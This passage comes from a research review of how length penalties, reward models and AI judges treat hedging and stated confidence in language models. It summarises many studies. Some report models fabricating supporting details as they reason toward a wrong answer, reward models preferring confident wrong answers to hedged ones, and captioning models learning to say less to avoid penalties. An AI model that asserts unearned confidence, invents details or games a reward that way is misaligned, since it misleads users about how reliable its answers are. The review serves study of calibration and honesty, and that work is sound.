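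They tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. The prompt asked for an answer as concise as possible, in a single phrase if the model could manage it. Any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose, which is a much stricter standard than a reader would apply in conversation. By inspecting verbose responses that were not fully correct, the researchers identified five types. One is needless formatting, such as quotation marks around the answer. The others look like this:

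| Type | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | "It is very large" |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | "Pistacia has more species" |
| Listing candidates | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | "Pig, donkey, rabbit" |
| Needless detail | Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard sprint? | Jakeem Grant | "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" |

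Every model gave some verbose responses on every set of questions. GPT-4o did so 29% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on exam questions to 50% on questions about whole books and film scripts. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, about 14%.

Verbose responses were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained, a measure that favors longer responses because they have more chances to include the right words. Even so, verbose responses scored 12 percentage points lower on average. The gap was widest on questions about research papers, where concise responses scored 63% and verbose ones 42%. Concise responses did better in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set.

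To test the link with uncertainty, the researchers measured the probability that three open models assigned to their own words, and how much a closed model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. In all four models, uncertainty rose with response length. Individual responses suggested a mechanism. When a model is unsure, no informative first word stands out, so it starts with a safe one, often taken from the question. That word rarely completes an answer, so the model has to keep writing.

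These results suggest that hard questions probably produce both the padding and the errors, in which case a shorter response to the same question would be no more accurate. It could also be more misleading. "Pig, donkey, rabbit" is a bad answer, but it includes the right animal, and a reader can see that the model is guessing. Shortening it to "Pig" would leave a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

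Zhang and colleagues propose reducing verbosity by discarding each verbose response and passing the question to a stronger model. On the questions about research papers, Mistral 7B gave verbose responses 64% of the time. Passing those questions to GPT-4o reduced the share to 17% of final responses. The method works because verbosity is a sign of uncertainty, and it would be a less reliable sign in a model trained to be brief whether or not it knows the answer.

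Writing more can also lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have expressed doubt. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave factual questions to 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and varied how long each model reasoned. The models had no access to outside sources, and most were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

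On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers. The share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Most of the increase came from attempts at questions the models had previously declined, which accounted for 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors. In one reasoning trace, gpt-oss-20b made up supporting details as it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

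Zhao, Hooi and Ng use information theory to explain this. They argue that if a fact cannot be inferred from the question, reasoning adds nothing to what the model already knows about it. Suppose a model attempts 50 out of 100 such questions and gets 20 wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 70 at the same error rate, it will get 28 wrong.

The effect is not universal. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined more questions. The study also concerns the length of the reasoning, and the final answer could be two words long however long the reasoning was. It is therefore good evidence that writing more does not reliably make a model more cautious, but only indirect evidence about the caveats in a long answer. *Implicit Compression Regularization* found that strong penalties on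 reasoning length lowered accuracy on problems that a model can work out step by step.

### Hedges that carry little information

Readers lose no information when a hedge is deleted if the model hedges as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Two studies from 2026 suggest that many hedges are almost this uninformative.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" correspond to different levels of confidence inside the model. A model could use these phrases differently from people, such as using "perhaps" when nearly certain, as long as it did so consistently.

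To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all sentences containing a given phrase to get the confidence behind that phrase. They did this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

The phrases expressed similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their confidence levels was 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model, which would be 6 to 23 percentage points if the mean were 80%. Their meanings also shifted between tasks. Predicting the model's confidence in a new sentence from the phrase's average confidence gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

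Most models did rank the phrases in a similar order across datasets, which seems to show that the differences mean something. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the agreement between rankings fell sharply for four of these five models:

| Model | Rank correlation, counting "no hedge" as a phrase | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|
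| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For most of these models, then, whether an answer hedges at all carries more stable information than whether it says "perhaps" or "it is likely", which carries little. Length correction would therefore lose little by replacing long hedges with short ones, but deleting hedges altogether would remove the distinction that the models make most consistently.

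This study prompted the model to answer succinctly and to hedge when unsure, so brevity and hedging are at least compatible when the prompt includes both instructions. The study compares hedges with the model's own confidence, which can be wrong, but readers need hedges that help them catch errors.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to find it among 24 similar ones and place it. The person cannot see the model's board. The researchers showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded games played with GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. The model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

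Each participant saw one of five versions. Some messages included a precise description of the piece the model had placed, and some of these also had hedges. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge only wrong moves, about half of them. In the other, they hedged wherever the model was unsure, based on its separate estimates of how likely each piece was to be the right one.

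| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With perfectly placed hedges, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. Their acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Acceptance of hedged correct moves fell further, from 87% to 49%.

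Hedges based on the model's uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. By a rough calculation, at these rates the hedges would stop people from accepting about five wrong moves and about five correct ones. If accepting a wrong move is as bad as rejecting a correct one, losing those hedges would do no harm on balance.

The test put the model's own hedges at an unusual disadvantage, however, because the model's confidence on the moves used in the study had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Over a larger set of 554 moves, the AUROC was 0.65. Hedges based on a better signal would fall somewhere between the model's own hedges and the perfectly placed ones, which show how much there is to gain. A per-token penalty lowers the reward equally for well-placed and badly placed hedges, so it would not by itself selectively preserve the better ones.

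The results also show that a few words can matter. The original messages averaged about 32 words and did nothing to help people tell right moves from wrong ones. The description added about five words and cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points. The perfectly placed hedges added an average of little more than one word per message and cut acceptance by another 21 points. A length correction that removed thirty empty words and kept these six would be a clear improvement, but removing the six would be a serious loss and would barely shorten the messages.

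### Rewards for vagueness and excess hedging

Some of the caution in long answers may exist because training rewarded it. A vague claim is hard to prove wrong, so raters and reward models may let it pass but mark down a specific mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias towards vagueness in reward models and AI judges, and offers this as a possible explanation.

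The study compared specific and vague answers to 100 questions about research on language processing. A language model rewrote each answer to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. Using rewrites for both versions kept side effects of rewriting from favoring either one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the standard.

Four reward models, all trained on the same widely used preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the answer pairs and chose the vague answer much more often than people did. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favored vague answers more than people did. After further training on examples in which the vague answer lost, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

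If training rewards noncommittal text, removing some of it brings answers closer to what people want. But this study uses "vagueness" to mean many broad claims in place of a few specific ones, which is different from hedging. One of its examples of a vague answer, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being," expresses no doubt. It is also short, so a length penalty would barely affect it and might even favor it over a specific answer that takes an extra sentence to explain how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. A reward model could overvalue vague answers like this one and still penalize the word "probably".

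Evidence about hedges themselves comes from image captioning, where a model can avoid errors by writing "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a fox". *ClaimDiff-RL* counters this in two ways. An AI judge checks each claim against the image and counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite statement. A separate discount then applies to captions with too many hedges:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})\big)$$

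Here $R$ is the reward, $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the number of hedging phrases, $n_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the number allowed for a caption of that length, and $c$ sets the strength of the discount. If $c$ were 0.1, a caption with six hedges and an allowance of three would keep 74% of its reward.

The two rules treat justified hedges differently. The judge can check whether the dog is clearly visible, so it can avoid penalizing a hedge about a blurred shape in the background. The discount only counts phrases, so it would also penalize justified hedges in a caption of a very unclear image. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no image to check a hedge against, which makes the judge's rule harder to apply outside captioning.

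The captioning experiments also provide evidence against the view that shorter answers lose only padding. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a single overall score from the AI judge. Captions quickly became much shorter, even though this reward had no length penalty. The models had learned to avoid mistakes by saying less, so their captions contained fewer false claims but also left out more of what was in the picture. When the judge had no reference caption to compare with, the model's score for counting objects on a public captioning test fell from 44.1 to 31.1, and its average across all categories fell from 69.5 to 65.8.

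## Do reward models and judges mark down hedging at equal length?

Both cases depend on whether reward models mark down a hedge for expressing doubt, regardless of its length. If they do, training may start to discourage hedges once the length bonus is gone. Otherwise, an exact length correction leaves hedges neutral, and a shorter answer can keep "I am not sure".

### Hedged and plain answers compared

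Fein and colleagues tested this on the same five reward models: the older DeBERTa model, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute (AllenAI). They used about 27,000 questions from four datasets: PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). Each answer had a plain form, "The answer is X", and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X."

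They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

Reward models and judges can reasonably deduct a little for hedging on a right answer, because the hedge makes the reader doubt something true. But they should still score a hedged right answer above a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one, because a hedge on a wrong answer warns the reader.

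None of the five reward models met this standard. The first two columns of figures below are simple averages over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Preferred hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer | Preferred hedged right answer to plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
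| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

Every model usually preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, except AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and three of the five models chose the plain wrong answer more often than not in that case. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already close to guessing on plain answers.

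Both reward models also preferred plain answers on questions they got wrong. Given two versions of the same right answer, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain one 98% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 94% on questions it got wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 95% and 74%.

This experiment used one stock phrase, which doesn't specify what is uncertain or why. It measures how much expressing doubt lowers the score when the hedge adds almost no other information. It does not show how reward models score a useful exception or a correction of a false premise.

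### Whether length explains the result

The hedge adds seven words, which nearly triples the length of "The answer is Paris." A reward model that penalizes length would score the hedged version lower even if it did not penalize uncertainty. Fein and colleagues did not control for this difference in length, but their test with lengthened answers to mathematics problems provides a comparison, because the correct answers in that test grew by a similar factor.

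| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the right answer was lengthened (points) | Change when it was hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −22.6 |

DeBERTa provides the clearest evidence that length is not the cause. It strongly favors longer answers, so the seven extra words should have raised the hedged version's score, but it still scored the unhedged wrong answer higher about two-thirds of the time.

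The four newer models penalized length in this test, but the pattern does not fit a length explanation, because AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most accuracy from lengthening and the least from hedging. For the three Skywork models, hedging reduced accuracy 1.7 to 3.6 times as much as lengthening did. These three also slightly favor longer answers on everyday prompts, as Lamparth and colleagues' correlations showed. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the two losses are similar, so length could account for much of its result. The comparison is rough because the lengthening test covered only mathematics, while the hedging test covered all four datasets.

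Another way to control for length is to compare doubtful phrases with confident ones, since both add words. *Relying on the Unreliable* did this with the same DeBERTa model, adding 30 common phrases to answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. The 2.7-point gap between confident and doubtful statements is a better estimate of the deduction for doubt itself than the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful ones.

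The most direct test would be to remove a reward model's length bias and then check how it scores hedges. Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from all five models but did not measure whether this changed how the models treated hedging.

Their results suggest that removing the length bonus from a model like DeBERTa should make hedges score worse, because the bonus offsets part of the deduction for doubt. The newer models already mark down a seven-word hedge, and an exact length correction would change that only slightly because they have little length bonus left on everyday prompts. A fixed penalty per token would lower the scores of hedges further.

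### Removing the penalty from the reward model

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty for hedging with the method they had used for length bias. This time the direction $\mathbf{p}$ is the difference between the average activations for hedged and plain answers, scaled to length one. They subtract the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

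Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. The average accuracy lost by hedging the right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The models also responded to hedges more sensibly, since the uniform penalty had been hiding some information about which answers deserved one. A reward model preferred the plain version of the right answer 59% to 72% of the time on questions it ranked correctly, depending on the model, but only 33% to 48% of the time on questions it got wrong.

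Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1% after the change. In 257 cases, a reward model switched to a different response. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the old ones, so the effect carried over to ordinary answers but was modest. Removing the directions for length, answer position and hedging together lowered accuracy only to 69.3%, so a developer could correct both length bias and the penalty for hedging. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on these altered rewards, and the hedging direction may partly reflect length, since the hedged examples were longer.

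Their second experiment held length almost constant by adding "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to an answer. They checked which label gave the right answer its highest score, then correlated that label with whether the reward model had identified the right answer. A higher correlation means the model scores the high-confidence label best mainly on questions where it identifies the right answer.

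They also removed the directions for the three confidence labels, which are separate from the hedging direction:

| Reward model | Original correlation | Directions half removed | Directions fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
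| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

Removing the full direction more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. In those two, the preference for a confidence label already carried information about correctness, and full removal deleted much of it. Removing half the direction did not lower the correlation for any model, while removing 1.5 times the direction left every correlation below 0.06. A developer would therefore need to choose the strength separately for each reward model.

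Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest original correlation, and Lamparth and colleagues used it as the reward model in the training run where a length penalty raised stated confidence. The reward model's fairly good link between confidence and correctness evidently did not prevent that rise.

### Reward models favor high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a closer test of confidence at equal length. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses, each with one response known to be better, from RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models. A prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and they attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response.

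| Reward model | Same better response: preferred high confidence | Same worse response: preferred high confidence | Preferred worse response with high confidence to better response with low confidence | Preferred worse response with no scores attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 97% | 87% | 59% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 97% | 94% | 52% | 17% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 60% | 59% | 36% | 25% |

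A reward model should favor high confidence in a good response, but the first two models favored it almost as often in the worse response. For ArmoRM, changing the scores alone raised the share of wrong choices from 8% to 59%. The third model, a policy trained with DPO whose probabilities serve as a reward, had a much weaker bias, so preference training does not always produce a strong preference for confidence.

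This is strong evidence of a bias unrelated to length, because the text is the same apart from a number. It is less direct evidence about hedges. A reward model could score "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2" without penalizing the word "probably", although the results of Fein and colleagues suggest that the two biases often occur together.

### Two ways to correct it in training

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. It uses pairs of responses with high and low confidence scores attached, and adds two comparisons for each pair:

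$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence in the winning response $y_w$, and the second trains it to do the reverse for the losing response $y_l$. The method doesn't need labels for factual correctness because it uses the raters' choice as a substitute.

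After this retraining, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred high confidence for 64% of the better responses and 38% of the worse ones, down from 97% and 94%. Without confidence scores attached, it preferred the worse response 18% of the time, almost the same as before.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the response, scores what remains, and then adjusts the result:

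$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if it states 90% confidence and 1.8 if it states 20%. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 20%. Stating high confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above the running average.

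PPO-C treats the reward as a measure of correctness, which it is not. If the reward model still favors length, PPO-C will encourage the policy to state higher confidence in its longer answers. The running average also covers different prompts, so the policy could learn to be confident on topics where scores are generally high.

Leng and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. These are the results for Llama 3 on school mathematics with reasoning:

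| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 54.8% | 0.437 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 0.52 |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 0.55 |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 0.56 |

If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was about 99.6% under ordinary PPO, 96% under PPO-M and 92% under PPO-C. About half of PPO-M's improvement in ECE over ordinary PPO therefore came from better accuracy, and most of PPO-C's came from lower confidence.

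PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt style, and PPO-C did in all 24. AUROC improved less reliably, rising in 13 combinations for PPO-M and 16 for PPO-C. The two methods were better at lowering excessive confidence than at making confidence higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Neither method reduced general quality much. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

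A version for DPO did better on this point. It raised AUROC in all 12 combinations tested on a Mistral model that had already gone through DPO. On school mathematics with reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Some of that gain came from the further training itself, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the confidence scores, raised AUROC to 0.60.

The experiments also show how the reward model's bias can pass to the policy. When Llama 3 was trained with an uncorrected reward model on prompts that asked it to state its confidence, its ECE on direct answers to common-sense questions was 0.222 and its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.173 and 0.58 after ordinary PPO. Its accuracy was 77%, so it must have claimed near certainty in almost every answer.

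Ordinary PPO did less damage than this. ECE rose above its starting value in only 11 of the 24 combinations, partly because accuracy often improved, though Leng and colleagues describe PPO as worsening calibration.

### How human raters respond to doubt

Existing measurements show a smaller and less consistent penalty for admitting uncertainty than writers on the subject often suggest. DeVilling (2025), for example, says in *The Polite Liar* that raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty" and that models learn confident fabrication as a result, but the essay offers no data of its own on this point.

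In the four preference datasets used to train the DeBERTa reward model, *Relying on the Unreliable* found doubtful phrases in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose responses with doubtful phrases 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain responses 9% more often than ones with confident phrases, possibly because plain statements already sound confident enough. In a separate experiment, people relied on an AI's answer about 90% of the time whether it was plain or marked as certain, and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

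So a small bias against hedging in the raters became a large one in the reward model, as happened with length. The dataset figures do not prove that raters objected to hedging itself, because hedged responses may also have been worse in other ways.

Hedged answers were probably worse on average. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination and overconfidence, 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged answers. A rater who cannot check an answer therefore has some reason to prefer the unhedged one, and a reward model trained on such choices will learn the same preference. But hedging only weakly predicted whether an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56), and 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. This correlation also cannot justify what Fein and colleagues found, because when two versions give the same wrong answer, a hedge in one is no reason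 to prefer the other.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative on tasks such as summarising news and describing products. One group of people rated the responses' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The ratings for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68.

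The authors also checked a subset of the responses themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response was assertive. They marked more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the authors found fewer. This suggests that tone affects how correct a response seems.

However, the cautious responses also tended to be shorter, and 24% of them refused the task, compared with 3.5% of ordinary responses. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when comparing error rates, but length remained a possible cause. The instruction to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic also produces caution that few readers would want in a product description.

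People can ignore hedging when they have a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave nine people reference answers and asked them whether a model's responses were correct. Each person judged 100 responses in one of three versions. They were right 87.3% of the time with both plain and confident wording, and 87.0% with uncertain wording. The sample is small, and raters in preference training rarely have a reference answer. Without one, confident wording may be among the few clues they have. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments on readers' trust also suggest this.

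In a puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often when the model hedged some of its other moves (62%, up from 56%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Hedging some statements may make the unhedged ones seem more certain.

### How AI judges respond to doubt

AI judges now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and they appear to penalize doubt more than people do. The study that gave nine people reference answers also tested five AI judges on the same kind of task, using a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took responses they knew to be correct or incorrect and added phrases expressing certainty or doubt, without changing the content.

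When given a reference answer, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct responses in plain form, 91.2% with confident phrases added and 73.7% with doubtful ones. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. Confident phrases also add words, so length cannot explain most of the drop in acceptance of doubtful responses. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, accepting 86.5% of the plain responses and 88.5% of the doubtful ones.

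In a second task, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. The wrong response was always plain:

| Judge | Right response plain | Right response with confident phrase | Right response with doubtful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
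| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

Here all five judges, including GPT-4-turbo, marked doubtful phrases down more than confident ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the right response lost 2.4 points with a confident phrase and 5.0 with a doubtful one, so nearly half of the 5.0-point drop came from adding any such phrase. The stronger judges were much less affected. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for the weaker ones probably overstate the penalty in current judges.

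*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data with AI judges, includes a separate rating for honesty. Its prompt tells the judge to consider whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, and to give credit for stating exactly where a mistake might be. If the judge can tell whether the response is correct, this should protect a well-placed hedge better than a single overall score would. A plain response with no hedging counts as confident under this prompt, so it should lose credit when it is wrong.

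Developers can also penalize hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, reduces the reward for image captions that hedge excessively. Correcting such a reward for length bias would not remove that penalty.

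## What happens to calibration when a model is trained under a length penalty?

A reward model's bias against hedging affects users only if the policy learns it during training. How much the policy learns depends partly on the strength of the length correction, because a correction that more than cancels the length bias rewards responses for being short.

### Corrections that overshoot

Some reward models favor brevity even without a length penalty. All four newer models that Fein and colleagues tested scored wrong mathematics answers above correct ones more often when the correct ones were longer. A policy trained on such rewards can already earn more reward by leaving things out, and a length penalty would add to that gain.

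Three of the four still slightly favor longer answers on everyday prompts, so a single correction can be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

Post-hoc calibration overshoots for a related reason. On everyday prompts it almost removed the pooled correlation between length and score, yet it left four of the five reward models favoring shorter answers to the same prompt. An invented example with two answers to each of two questions shows how both can happen:

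| Answer | Tokens | Score | Score after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, shorter answer | 50 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| Easy question, longer answer | 100 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Hard question, shorter answer | 300 | 5.0 | 1.58 |
| Hard question, longer answer | 350 | 4.8 | 0.82 |

On each question, the shorter answer scores 0.2 points higher. The pooled correlation between length and score is still 0.97 before the correction, which looks like a severe bias towards long answers but arises only because the hard question draws both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting the straight line that best fits all four answers removes 0.0114 points per token and brings the pooled correlation to zero. It also widens the shorter answer's lead to 0.77 points.

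Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so it responds to the correlation among those answers, not the correlation pooled across prompts. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would change the pooled correlation but not which answer is selected.

Lamparth and colleagues measured how the correction changed which answers reward models selected. A one-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer with and without the correction. The length-adjusted win rate compares the corrected selections with the uncorrected ones.

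| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, everyday prompts | Win rate of corrected picks | Same-prompt correlation, mathematics | Accuracy of picks, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
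| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

In mathematics, the correction overshot, and all four newer models came to favor longer solutions. This may be because harder problems lead to longer solutions with lower scores, so a pooled correction adds reward for length.

The effect on quality was small and mixed. The answers AllenAI-Llama-8B picked were 3.6 points less accurate in mathematics, but the largest overshoot on everyday prompts, −0.228, came with the highest win rate, so overshooting apparently does not always make answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure hedging or confidence in the selected answers, so their results show how a correction can miss its target but not what happens to calibration.

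Removing the length direction from the reward model's activations overshot less. In mathematics, it cut the average size of the same-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average accuracy of the picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

### The GRPO experiment

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies under a length penalty and measured their calibration. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already follows instructions, and used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The penalty subtracted λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained each setting with four random seeds.

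GRPO, like best-of-N selection, compares only responses to the same prompt. For each prompt the policy wrote four responses, and GRPO turned each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can magnify a small overcorrection. Suppose four responses have 150, 180, 210 and 240 tokens, and the reward model gives one extra point for every 30 tokens. Without a penalty, the longest response scores 3 points more than the shortest. A penalty with λ = 4 subtracts 3.6 points over the same 90 tokens, so the shortest now scores 0.6 more than the longest. After division by $\sigma$, training pushes towards the shortest response as hard as it would have pushed towards the longest without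 the penalty. Real responses also differ in quality, which dampens the effect.

The researchers tested each policy after 600 training steps, using prompts it had not seen. They measured response length on 50 UltraFeedback prompts, multiple-choice accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions, and accuracy and calibration on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave a short guess and a probability, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the guess matched the reference answer. The last row of the table shows a separate flattery test, in which the user challenged the policy's answer. Brackets give 95% intervals.

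| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
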